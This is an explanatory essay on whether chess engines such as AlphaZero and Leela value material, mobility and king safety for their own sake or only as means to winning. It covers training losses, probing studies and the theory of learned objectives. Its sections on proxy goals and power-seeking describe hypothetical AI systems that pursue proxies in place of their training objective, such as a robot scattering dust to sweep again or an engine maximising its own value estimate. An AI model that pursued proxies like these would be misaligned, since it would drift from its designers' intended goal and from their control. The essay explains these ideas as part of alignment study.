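# Chess concepts inside value networks and what the engine is aiming at

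## What a chess value network is trained to predict

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built on the same design, judge chess positions with a neural network. The networks learned from games the engines played against themselves, not from chess knowledge written by hand. Researchers have since found ideas familiar from chess books inside these networks, including material (who has more pieces), mobility and king safety. It is unclear whether this means the engine cares about these things, or what it reveals about the engine's goal.

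In one position, White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on b2, rooks on a8 and f8, and pawns on a7, g7 and h7. On the usual scale (queen nine, rook five, bishop or knight three, pawn one), White has 15 points and Black has 22. White moves the queen to g8, next to the black king, giving check. The knight guards g8, so the king cannot capture the queen and the rook on f8 must. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black's own rook and pawns occupy every square next to the king.

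Along the way White's material balance falls by nine pawns, from seven behind to sixteen behind. The value of the position, meaning the result to expect from it on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, moves in the opposite direction. Between players who sometimes overlook such moves, White's expected result before the sacrifice is somewhere below +1. Once the queen stands on g8, Black has a single legal reply and White has mate in one, so the correct value is +1. (With perfect play it was +1 all along.)

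An engine might value the queen only for what it contributes to winning, and in this position the queen contributes more by being captured than by staying on the board. Or the engine might count the lost queen as a real loss that the win has to outweigh. Either kind of engine could play the queen to g8, so telling them apart requires looking at how the engine learned to rate positions.

### Self-play, search and the result

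Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the method. AlphaZero starts with the rules of chess and a network whose parameters, written θ, are random numbers. The network takes a position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The policy head computes the first output, p, which is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. The value head computes the second, v, which is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The two heads share a large body, which does most of the computing.

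AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. Before each move it runs a look-ahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulated lines of play. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows one move after another until it arrives at a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the estimate back along the line, where it enters a running average for every move on the way. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the Leela project's own documentation, gives the rule for choosing which move to follow at each step. The search takes the move with the largest Q + U, where Q is the move's average estimate so far and

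U = k · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of visits to the move, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and k is a constant. U starts high for moves with a high probability and shrinks as they are visited more, so the search gradually relies less on the policy head and more on the averages. In match play the engine then makes the move with the most visits, but in training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, which gives more varied games.

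When a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw, the search uses the score given by the rules of chess instead of an estimate from the network. In the smothered mate above, the policy head might well give the queen move a tiny probability, so the search would try it late. But Black has only one reply, and once a simulation tries the knight move after it, the search adds an exact win to the average, and later simulations tend to follow the same line. The queen's nine points affect the search only if the network's estimates reflect them.

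The same network plays both sides of a training game. When the game is over, the rules fix the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts θ by gradient descent, that is, by many small steps that each reduce an error, and the error is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the parameters small and does not matter here. In the middle term, π is the set of move probabilities that the search derives from its visit counts. This term is smallest when p matches π, so the policy head learns to predict those probabilities. The value head learns from the first term, the squared gap between its estimate and the game's result.

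Squaring the gap has a consequence that is easy to work out. Suppose that, of the games that pass through positions of a certain kind, a share W end in a win, D in a draw and L in a loss. If the value head gives all these positions the same estimate v, its average squared error is

W(1 − v)² + D·v² + L(1 + v)²

and this is smallest when v = W − L. With 60 per cent wins, 30 per cent draws and 10 per cent losses, the best possible estimate is 0.5, which is simply the average result. Hence Silver and colleagues write v ≈ E[z | s], the expected result given the position. The expectation is over the games that the engine actually plays, mistakes included, and a value head with no error at all on those games could still differ from the verdict of perfect play.

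This formula has no term for pieces. By contrast, the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played in a 100-game match, without losing a game, used features its programmers had written by hand, including material, mobility and king safety. Its basic evaluation was a weighted sum of those features. AlphaZero started with the rules and trained for about nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself. If its network uses material, it learned to do so because that helped reduce the error.

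Nothing in the formula rewards the value head for winning. If it outputs −1 in a hopeless position and the game is then lost, its prediction is exactly right. The preference for winning comes from the search, which favors moves with high estimates.

The value head is also linked a little less closely to actual checkmates than the formula suggests. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained the system again to study it. They let 20 per cent of the games run to the end. In the rest, a side resigned once the value head estimated its expected score at 5 per cent or less, so the network's own forecast helped to determine the result it then learned from.

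Leela Chess Zero is trained in the same way. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its training on self-play games in which the search chooses the moves. The policy head learns from the search's visit counts, and the value head learns from the final result, predicting separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The paper also shows that the two heads can disagree. It examines 8,648 chess puzzles in which some middle layer of the network favours the winning move but the policy head's final output favours another. Sacrifices feature in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the move the policy head favours instead is usually a quiet one. Yet in 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, the value head gives a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy head's choice. Claims about how "the network" evaluates a sacrifice should therefore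 specify which head they refer to.

### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning to which AlphaZero belongs, reward is what an agent scores for its own sake, and value is the total reward to expect from some point onward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the field, gives the natural rewards for chess as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The return from a position is the sum of all later rewards:

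G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

In chess, every reward before the last is zero, so the return G equals the game's result z. The value of a position is therefore the expected result, which the value head estimates. A position in which White is a queen ahead has a reward of 0, like any other unfinished position, although its value may be close to +1.

Sutton and Barto write that a chess agent should be rewarded only for winning, and not for subgoals such as capturing pieces or controlling the centre, because it might find a way to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. Suppose a designer adds 0.3 to the reward for each pawn's worth of material gained and subtracts 0.3 for each pawn's worth lost. In the smothered mate, giving up the queen, which is worth nine pawns, then lowers the total reward by 2.7, while winning instead of losing raises it by only 2. An agent that maximised its total reward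 would keep the queen and lose the game, provided that it could lose without giving up much more material. With a bonus of 0.01 per pawn, it would sacrifice the queen, and most of its games would presumably look like those of an agent with no material bonus.

### Ends and means

Philosophers and AI researchers draw a closely related distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. Arbital, an explanatory wiki to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed many of the entries on AI, defines both in *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*. An agent wants something instrumentally when it wants it for the sake of something else. People open a car door in order to drive somewhere, and hardly anyone enjoys opening the door. A terminal preference does not derive from further consequences. Someone who likes eating chocolate need not work out what the chocolate will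 lead to. (Programmers also call the last position of a game "terminal", which is a different use of the word. "Final position" avoids the confusion.)

Arbital describes the world as a web of events linked by cause and effect. Terminal value belongs to a particular event, or to a stretch of history up to some point, regardless of what happens afterwards. Instrumental value depends on an event's real or expected future, so a sum of instrumental values isn't meaningful because it may count the same good several times.

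Adding up the values of successive positions in a chess game counts the same result more than once. Suppose White wins a pawn, later promotes the extra pawn to a queen, and gives checkmate with that queen. The value of White's position might be 0.4 after the first step, 0.9 after the second and 1 at the end. These values add up to 2.3, although the game is worth only one point, because all three are forecasts of the same win. The rewards for the three steps are 0, 0 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 1.

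Checkmate and the piece count can both be read from the board without looking ahead, but that does not make either one terminal. A quantity is terminal for an agent if the agent would still value it when it led to nothing else. An agent that values material only as a means to winning has no reason to regret losing the queen on g8, but one that values material even slightly for its own sake has some reason to, though the win may easily outweigh it.

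### What training rewards and what the system pursues

These definitions apply to an agent whose goals are already known. Trained networks add a complication, for which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the standard vocabulary. The paper distinguishes what a system "is optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for", if it optimizes for anything. The base objective, or training objective, is the criterion the training process uses to select among possible systems. If the trained system itself searches among options for those that score well by some internal criterion, that criterion is its mesa-objective, or learned objective. Programmers write down the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to produce.

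The goal an agent learns can differ from the goal it was trained on. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It would score the same in training whether it had learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the door or for a red object.

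A network may also have no learned objective. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person designed it to, but the cap has no objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues think that most image classifiers are similar, because training made them accurate but they do not search for anything. They define a third notion, the behavioral objective, which is the objective that perfect inference from a system's behaviour would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap, but knowing this isn't useful.

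AlphaZero's network is trained to minimize the error l, and the value head's part of that error measures how accurately it forecasts the game's result. The engine as a whole does search for moves with high estimates, but people wrote that search rather than training it. The formula does not show whether the network has an objective of its own, or whether material could be part of it.

### Concepts and probes

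McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, specified in advance by a person, that turns a position into a number. Material, for example, is the difference between the two sides' total piece values. Mobility measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's, and king safety measures how well a king is protected. They took all three definitions from Stockfish's code. They note that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, since engines differ and no grandmaster judges a position exactly as Stockfish does.

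To look for a concept they use a probe, a simple model that tries to predict the concept from the network's internal activations, which are the numbers a layer produces while it processes a position. Each layer of their AlphaZero network has 16,384 of them. If x is that list of numbers, the probe for a concept such as mobility is

g(x) = w·x + b

which is a weighted sum plus a constant. They fit the weights on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and test the result on 30,000 other positions. The score is r², which is 1 when the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. They keep the probe simple on purpose. A powerful one could work out mobility for itself from almost any description of the board, and its success would then reflect the probe's abilities more than the network's.

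A high probe score needs careful interpretation because the network's input is the whole position, which already contains all the information about material and mobility. Strictly speaking, computation inside the network cannot add information. It can only put information into a form that a weighted sum can use. McGrath and colleagues therefore run the same probe on the raw input as a control, and another on random numbers to check that the method does not find patterns where none exist. They also warn that a probe may detect some other quantity that correlates with the concept, and that it measures a correlation, which does not establish that the network uses the concept.

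Their probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero, and few people in the dispute over goals need to contest that. Suppose a probe recovers the material balance from a value network almost perfectly. One person will say that the network represents material because it helps predict who wins, and that winning is all the engine is after. Another will say that the engine chooses its moves by the network's estimate, so whatever changes the estimate is part of what the engine pursues. A third will say that the probe has found information about the board but no evidence about goals. All three accept the same r² but disagree about what the presence of that information implies about the engine's goals.

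## The case that material, mobility and king safety are means to a win

One view is that an engine like AlphaZero aims only to win, and tracks material because material helps predict a win. The argument starts from training, where the only reward is for the game's result and the value head is scored only on how well it predicts that result. If two kinds of position lead to the same mix of wins, draws and losses, the best estimate is the same for both, whatever pieces are on the board. So an extra rook, an exposed king or a pawn about to promote can affect the value head's estimate only as evidence about the result.

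The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that training brought the network's error close to the minimum, since a half-trained network may overrate a queen because it is inaccurate. The second, contentious assumption is that the engine's goal, if it has one, is the result of the game and not the network's forecast of that result.

The argument also implies a test. Before a game ends, an agent that only wants to win will usually prefer having a queen to not having one, so that preference settles nothing. Once the game is over, the queen has nothing left to contribute. Write z for the result and m for the agent's material balance in the final position. An agent that treats material purely as a means ranks finished games by

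U = z

and an agent that also values material a little for its own sake might rank them by

U = z + 0.01m

The smothered mate leaves White 16 points behind, so the second agent gives it 0.84. It gives 1.09 to a slower win in which White finishes nine points ahead. The first agent gives both games 1. The same holds for mobility and king safety: among finished games with the same result, an agent that only wants to win is indifferent to the concept. (An agent that collected a bonus for material but had to pay it all back by the end, an arrangement known as potential-based shaping, would be indifferent too.)

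An experiment with AlphaZero comes fairly close to this test. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained the system from scratch on classical chess and on nine variants with small rule changes. In 10,000 fast games of a variant that lets players capture their own pieces, about 1 per cent of these self-captures removed the player's own queen, mostly in winning positions where the capture was unnecessary. In a variant where stalemating the opponent wins the game instead of drawing it, AlphaZero often gave stalemate when checkmate was also available, and 37.2 per cent of its decisive games ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues attribute the queen captures to the training, which gave AlphaZero no incentive to win quickly.

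An engine with a strong preference for keeping its queen would not give it up for nothing. A very weak preference is harder to rule out, because in a completely won position the estimate is close to +1 whatever happens to the queen, and a preference worth a thousandth of a point could easily be lost in the noise of the search.

### When the concepts appear in training

If the network learned to represent material because doing so reduced its prediction error, material should appear in the network when it becomes useful for prediction. McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero through a million training steps, saving a copy of the network every 1,000 steps, and ran their probes on many of these copies at each of the 20 layers in the network's shared body. Many concepts became easier to read from about 32,000 steps. The probe for Stockfish's total score, which combines all of its hand-written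 features, did badly at first, began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. After ten layers, its r² was above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onward. A second training run produced similar results.

The probes locate information inside the network, but do not relate it to the value head's output. For that, McGrath and colleagues fitted another model, which predicts the estimate v from the concepts alone:

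v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is the list of concept values for a position, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, and AlphaZero's value head ends with the same function. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and b is zero. The first extra pawn then raises the estimate from 0 to 0.20, but going from nine extra pawns to ten raises it only from 0.95 to 0.96. A forecast of the result should flatten like this, because extra material adds little once the game is nearly won. However, the flattening comes from the researchers' choice of curve, so it isn't a finding.

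The first model used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, its weights had converged towards the textbook piece values, which the network had never been given. A second model used six of Stockfish's broader scores, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to gain weight at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. Space, which measures how much of the board a side controls, gained weight late, and its weight remained small. Imbalance, Stockfish's correction for particular combinations of pieces, contributed almost nothing.

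The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik found a similar order in the engine's play. Before seeing the measurements, he looked at samples of 100 games between earlier and later copies of the system. In his judgement, the copy from 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely and lost games because of it. The copy from 32,000 steps handled material well but underestimated attacks on its king. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could sometimes accept a sacrifice, survive the attack and win with the extra material.

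A network that learns whatever best predicts the result would plausibly develop in this order. Early in training, when play is poor, the side with more pieces presumably tends to win, while an exposed king predicts little until the players know how to attack it. But the curves would look the same if the network had somehow acquired material as a goal first and king safety later. The curves also show only correlations, because the regression relates the estimate to the concepts over 100,000 positions without looking inside the network. Some of the weight on king safety may therefore belong to other features that tend to accompany it.

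### What happens to material in the later layers

McGrath and colleagues found that, in well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for material, threats and imbalance were easiest to read from an early layer, and that r² fell sharply after that layer. They suggest that later layers may use the information and then discard it, or may keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. They infer that the concepts are probably intermediate results that help later layers but do not feed directly into the value estimate or the move probabilities.

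If material is a means to a win, one would expect a network to compute it as an intermediate result. A network that counts pieces to forecast the outcome no longer needs the count once it has formed the forecast.

The later layers may, however, keep the information in a more complicated form. The penalty on the probe's weights forces it to rely on a small share of the activations, so information spread over many of them can seem to be missing. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the low scores for threats. The value head also has non-linear steps and might use information that a linear probe misses. The findings on material are mixed. For a simpler measure that only counts pieces, the difference between the two sides became easier to read in deeper layers, which suggests that the later layers do contain some compact evaluation of material.

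Research on the board game Hex gives some support to the idea of intermediate results. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to build a chain across the board wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues probed how a network trained with AlphaZero's method represents patterns that help a player connect cells. The network represented a pattern best in its final layers when using it would win the game, and in its middle layers when it was useful only for a longer plan.

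Lovering and colleagues tested whether the agent also used these patterns by building positions that the player can win only by responding with the right pattern. By the end of training, the agent could use all of the helpful patterns to win. The full search began passing these tests earlier than the policy head alone did. This fits the view that the search finds patterns because they win games, and that the network then learns them from the search.

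The chess probes suggest that AlphaZero's network represents what a piece is about to contribute, and not merely that it is on the board. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the tenth-layer probe for Stockfish's total score had its largest errors, the worst 0.05 per cent. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can count that queen at full value because Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges separately. AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected the coming capture. Twelve positions are a small sample, but a forecast of the result should likewise discount a queen that is about to be captured.

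### Changing features inside Leela

Researchers can check whether a network uses the information a probe finds by changing that information inside the network and watching the output. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* with BT4, a recent Leela network. BT4 is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models.

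The researchers trained simplified substitutes for the network's components, in which only a few units are active at a time. These units, called features, tend to have recognisable meanings. Three chess players rated how consistently features and ordinary neurons responded to the same thing, from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the neurons. Several features correspond to parts of material, mobility and king safety. One marks the player's own pawns, another the squares a knight can reach, and another the squares next to the enemy king where a queen could give check.

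Their main example is a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 supports the capture. BT4's policy head gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, and prefers a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8 per cent. The researchers then changed individual features:

- They copied the feature for "an enemy rook defends this square" onto h7, which no rook actually defends. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent.
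- They strongly suppressed the features that carry the bishop's control of h7. The probability fell to 0.7 per cent.
- They switched off the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2. The probability rose to 90.6 per cent, about as high as when they took the pawn off the board.

The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the checkmate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to the pawn's defense of the queen on h3, which makes moving the queen seem less urgent. So the pawn affects the choice of move through what it protects, and in this position the effect is harmful.

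Evidence that a network uses a feature does not show that the network values it for its own sake. The experiments also measured only move probabilities, so they do not show how the same features affect the value head, which can disagree with the policy head.

### Piece values under different rules

If pieces are means to a win, their worth should change when the rules change what they can do. Tomašev and colleagues estimated piece values for classical chess and all nine variants. For each one they took 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero played against itself and fitted the model

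g(s) = tanh(w·d)

where d contains a constant and the differences in the numbers of each type of piece. They chose the weights that best predicted the result z, and then divided them by the weight of a pawn. The values therefore describe which pieces go with winning in AlphaZero's games, whereas the regression by McGrath and colleagues describes the value head's estimates. For classical chess both methods give values close to the traditional ones.

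The table gives the results for classical chess and six of the variants, with a pawn worth 1 in each.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from the second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
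| Pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Piece values stay fairly close to the classical ones when a rule change does not affect how pieces move, but they change much more when pawns become more mobile. With sideways pawns, a rook is worth 47 per cent less than in classical chess and a queen 38 per cent less. These values are measured in pawns, so the drop mostly means that pawns have become stronger, and it changes which trades make sense. Giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn of value in classical chess but gains 0.2 pawns with sideways pawns. Tomašev and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero often made such exchanges in that variant.

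The same training settings produced players with different priorities, depending on what helped them win. Training evidently does not make a network value a queen at nine pawns regardless of the rules. But each network learned its variant from scratch, so the comparison does not show what a network trained on classical chess would do if someone changed the rules afterwards. It might keep a learned preference for rooks even if rooks had become less useful. Researchers have studied this kind of question in simpler agents, using experiments with keys and doors.

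Losing chess (antichess) also changes the goal. A player who can capture must do so, the king is an ordinary piece, and under the usual rules a player wins by running out of pieces or legal moves. AlphaZero's training formula would stay the same, with z set to +1 for the side that got rid of its pieces. A value head trained on these games should learn that losing the last few pieces brings a player closer to winning, although earlier in the game a player may need pieces to force the opponent to capture. King safety would not help it predict the winner, since there is no checkmate.

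Reversing the goal does not always reverse the value of material, though. In a selfmate, a kind of chess problem, White has to force Black to checkmate White. White usually needs a lot of material for this, because Black will avoid giving mate if any other move is available. An observer who saw only White gathering pieces and restricting Black's king could not tell whether White was trying to win or to lose.

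### Why random scores favour mobility

Mobility is useful for an even wider range of goals, and a program can favor it without being given a preference for it. Beal and Smith (1994) had a chess program evaluate positions with random numbers. It played at random when it searched one ply (a move by one side) ahead, but its strength increased rapidly as it searched deeper.

Part of the improvement could have come from checkmates, since a deeper search finds more of them and scores them correctly. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, the experimenters controlled for this with a comparison program that searched to the same depth but scored every unfinished position as zero and chose at random between moves with equal scores. In another experiment, both programs counted material and one added a random number worth less than a pawn. At a depth of five plies,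 the version with the random number scored 63 per cent. When both programs also followed sequences of captures to their end before counting material, it scored 97 per cent.

The explanation is a matter of probability. Suppose that each position at the end of a searched line gets a random score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a player can choose between n of them. The best score is below x only if all n scores are, and the probability of that is xⁿ. The average of the best score is therefore

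∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

With 5 moves to choose from, the best score averages 0.83, and with 40 it averages 0.98. The opponent chooses the lowest score, which averages 1/(n + 1) with n replies, or 0.17 with 5 and 0.02 with 40. So the search tends to pick moves that leave the program many options and the opponent few. This still holds when both sides choose. If the opponent has 20 replies and the program then has 40 moves after each, the average outcome is 0.91. If the program has only 5, it is 0.50.

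Levene and Fenner proved a more general version in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. If one move never gives the opponent more choice later on than another move would, and never gives the player less, a search on random scores picks it at least as often as the other. Their proof assumes that after a given move, all positions at the same depth offer the same number of moves. It does not establish that mobile positions are good, because that depends on the game. They also show that searching deeper does not always help.

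In chess, mobility tends to go with winning. Eliot Slater, who studied statistics from master games, suggested in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* that a computer might play tolerable strategy simply by maximising its advantage in mobility. Go is different, because both sides can play on almost any empty point and the number of moves shrinks steadily whoever is ahead. In *An Answer*, a short reply to a reader, Beal (1994) wrote that random scores might not help in Go unless the program also counted captured stones. He expected them to help in nearly all games that people enjoy, and thought they might allow a learning program to improve from nothing, even far from the end of the game.

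AlphaZero also starts from a random network, but its search averages estimates, whereas Beal and Smith's program took the highest or lowest, so the calculation above does not carry over directly. The experiment is still relevant because someone watching their program play might have concluded that it wanted mobility, even though its evaluations changed from one search to the next and contained no preference apart from the exact scores for finished games.

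### Features that serve almost any goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, asked a related question about agents that do have a stable goal. They consider a single agent in an environment and average over many goals it might have, each described by a reward function. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well an agent that starts there could do on average:

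POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total reward from s onward if the agent acts as well as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. Suppose an agent in s can move to any of n states and must then stay there, and the rewards of those states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The formula then gives n/(n + 1), which is the average value of the largest of the n rewards.

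Their theorems compare two actions, one of which keeps more options open because it can lead to an exact counterpart of everything the other can lead to, and to additional possibilities. If the rewards in any reward function are reassigned among the states in every possible way, then among the versions that favour one action over the other, at least half favour the one that keeps more options open. In a simple case, one action leads to a choice of 40 final outcomes and the other to a choice of 5 different ones. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, the action with 40 outcomes is right 40 times out of 45, or 89 per cent of the time.

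The theorems concern agents that act optimally, which trained agents rarely do, according to the paper. Some of the results apply only to agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present. The options must also match in the exact way the paper describes, which chess positions seldom allow, and applying the theorems to chess would require holding the opponent's behaviour fixed. Finally, the theorems count over many possible goals, while chess has one rule for who wins. They therefore do not predict that AlphaZero will seek mobility, though they help explain why keeping options open is useful for so many different goals.

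Mobility is useful for many goals, so finding it in a network is weak evidence about which goal the network has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe would find mobility in 95 per cent of engines whose goal is to win and in 90 per cent of engines whose goal is to promote as many pawns as possible. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, finding mobility would shift the odds only to about 51 to 49. Evidence that the goal is winning therefore has to come mainly from the training set-up and from what the engine does when mobility or material conflicts with the win. The smothered mate is such a conflict, since a player who cared most about mobility would have kept the queen and played on.

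## The case that the engine pursues its learned evaluation and not the win

AlphaZero's search steers towards positions that the network rates highly. AlphaZero wins because those ratings are usually right, but if the network overrates some kind of position, the search will steer towards those positions too. On this view, the engine pursues its learned evaluation, and winning tends to follow when that evaluation is accurate.

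The simplest example is a chess program with no neural network. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a program that tries to maximise piece value three turns ahead. The entry calls piece value an instrumental value that serves the program's "implicit" terminal value of winning, but nothing in the program as described refers to winning. Suppose it has no separate rule for checkmate and is playing White in a position where it can force a smothered mate by giving up its queen. The sacrifice would leave White 16 points behind, and White can avoid falling that far behind by keeping the queen. The program therefore keeps it and misses the forced win. Its programmers would call that a blunder, even though the program correctly followed its formula for piece value.

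So the goal of winning seems to belong to the programmers. The wiki entry draws the same distinction for artificial general intelligence, excluding the makers' purpose from the system's terminal values. It also says that humans do not have evolution's "implicit goal", the spread of their genes, as a goal of their own. By the same standard, piece value would be the chess program's terminal value. One could reply that so simple a program has no terminal values, and the entry does warn that the concept does not usefully apply to every AI, but in that case winning is not a terminal value of the program either.

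A programmer could add a rule that gives checkmate an enormous score. The program would then play for mate whenever it found one within three turns, and for pieces the rest of the time. AlphaZero is built rather like this modified program, but it uses a network's estimate instead of a piece count.

### Estimates in place of results

An engine that could search every line to the end of the game would need no value head. It would compare results, and nothing else would affect its choices. AlphaZero can do this only near the end. If n of the N simulations that pass through a move reach a final position, the move's average is

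Q = (z₁ + … + zₙ + vₙ₊₁ + … + v_N)/N

where each z is a real result and each v is an estimate, all counted from the side of the player choosing the move. In the opening n is normally zero, so the engine compares estimates with other estimates. In the smothered mate, Q may soon be mostly an average of real results. On this reasoning AlphaZero as a whole does not optimise its reward, although a program that searched on rewards alone would.

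The difference shows up when the network is wrong. Write the estimate as v = V + e, where V is the true expected result and e is the error. The search only ever has the sum. If the network overrates attacks on the king by 0.1, the engine will choose an attack worth 0.50 over a quiet move worth 0.55. (Whether the extra 0.1 is a mistaken forecast or a liking for attacks depends on how one splits the estimate into belief and utility.)

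Picking the move with the highest estimate also tends to favor moves that the network overrates. Suppose that 20 moves all lead to positions worth 0.3, and that the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.49, although no move is worth more than 0.3. AlphaZero's search weakens this effect by averaging over many positions, but averaging does not remove an error that all those positions share, such as a tendency to overrate attacks.

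This view therefore makes AlphaZero's failures easier to find. Someone who thinks AlphaZero pursues its estimates will expect it to play well where they are good and will look for failures where they are poor, whereas someone who thinks it pursues the win will expect it to play well everywhere.

AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, had a value network that estimated results and a policy network that had learned to predict expert players' moves. It was much stronger with both than with the value network alone, probably because the policy network narrowed the search. A Go player can have up to 361 moves to choose from, and picking out a few promising ones lets the search look further ahead along each. AlphaZero's policy head does the same job. But the search may never properly examine a move that the policy head rates poorly, so the engine's play depends on learned habits as well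 as learned estimates.

### Proxy goals

So far the error e could be an accident. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a trained system might consistently pursue something other than its training objective. They call a learned objective pseudo-aligned if it agrees with the training objective on past training data but may differ from it on other data. In proxy alignment, the system optimises a proxy that is causally linked to the training objective, and the causation can run in either direction.

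In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy brings about the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Similarly, a chess engine whose goal was to capture pieces would do well in training, because captures usually help to win. But with an overwhelming advantage, it might let its opponent promote a pawn so that it could capture the new queen, and delay checkmate while there was anything left to capture.

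In instrumental alignment, achieving the training objective brings about the proxy. Another imagined robot has the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors because that is where the dust is, until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The chess counterpart is an engine whose goal is a high output from its own value head. Usually the best way to get one is to reach a winning position, but a lost position that the value head wrongly scores as won would work just as well.

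The proxy and the training objective can also share a cause. For example, trapping enemy pieces helps both to win material and to give checkmate, so an engine that pursued material would learn to trap them and would win many games as a result.

Training could produce such proxies because, as with the red doors, two objectives that lead to the same behaviour receive the same score. Proxies also save computation. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to connect a stubbed toe with having fewer descendants decades later, and disliking pain takes much less computation. Likewise, 800 simulations will not trace an extra pawn on move 10 through to checkmate on move 60, so an engine benefits from having learned the pawn's value in advance.

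But AlphaZero can store that usefulness in its forecast of the result without having a separate goal of winning pawns. Approximate alignment, another of Hubinger and colleagues' categories, seems to fit better. In this category, the learned objective is roughly the same function as the training objective and differs only because the system cannot represent it exactly. Since AlphaZero's search did not come from training, all these categories apply to it only by analogy.

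### Values in the way an agent divides the world

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that an agent's values may lie partly outside both its rewards and its estimates of value. Her main example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer thinks mixing meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks which of the two to have. The question affects what she eats, since asking "spicy or not?" might have led to a different meal.

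Aronowitz holds that Masha is ambivalent and has not simply failed to update her picture of the world. The way she divides up her options carries information about values that is missing from her current rewards, and her past explains where that information came from. Aronowitz concludes that for humans, dividing up options in this way is part of valuing.

Applied to chess, the argument would suggest that king safety could belong to an engine's values just because the network sorts positions by it. But Aronowitz limits her claim to humans and other agents with similar limitations, and accepts that in some artificial agents the divisions merely reflect the reward. She describes a designer who first fixes a reward for escaping from hedge mazes, and then chooses the representation c with the highest value

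VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan made with c, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. An agent that has to escape needs little more than a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs their height and length. An observer might guess an agent's job from its representation, but the representation adds nothing to what the agent values, because the reward determined it.

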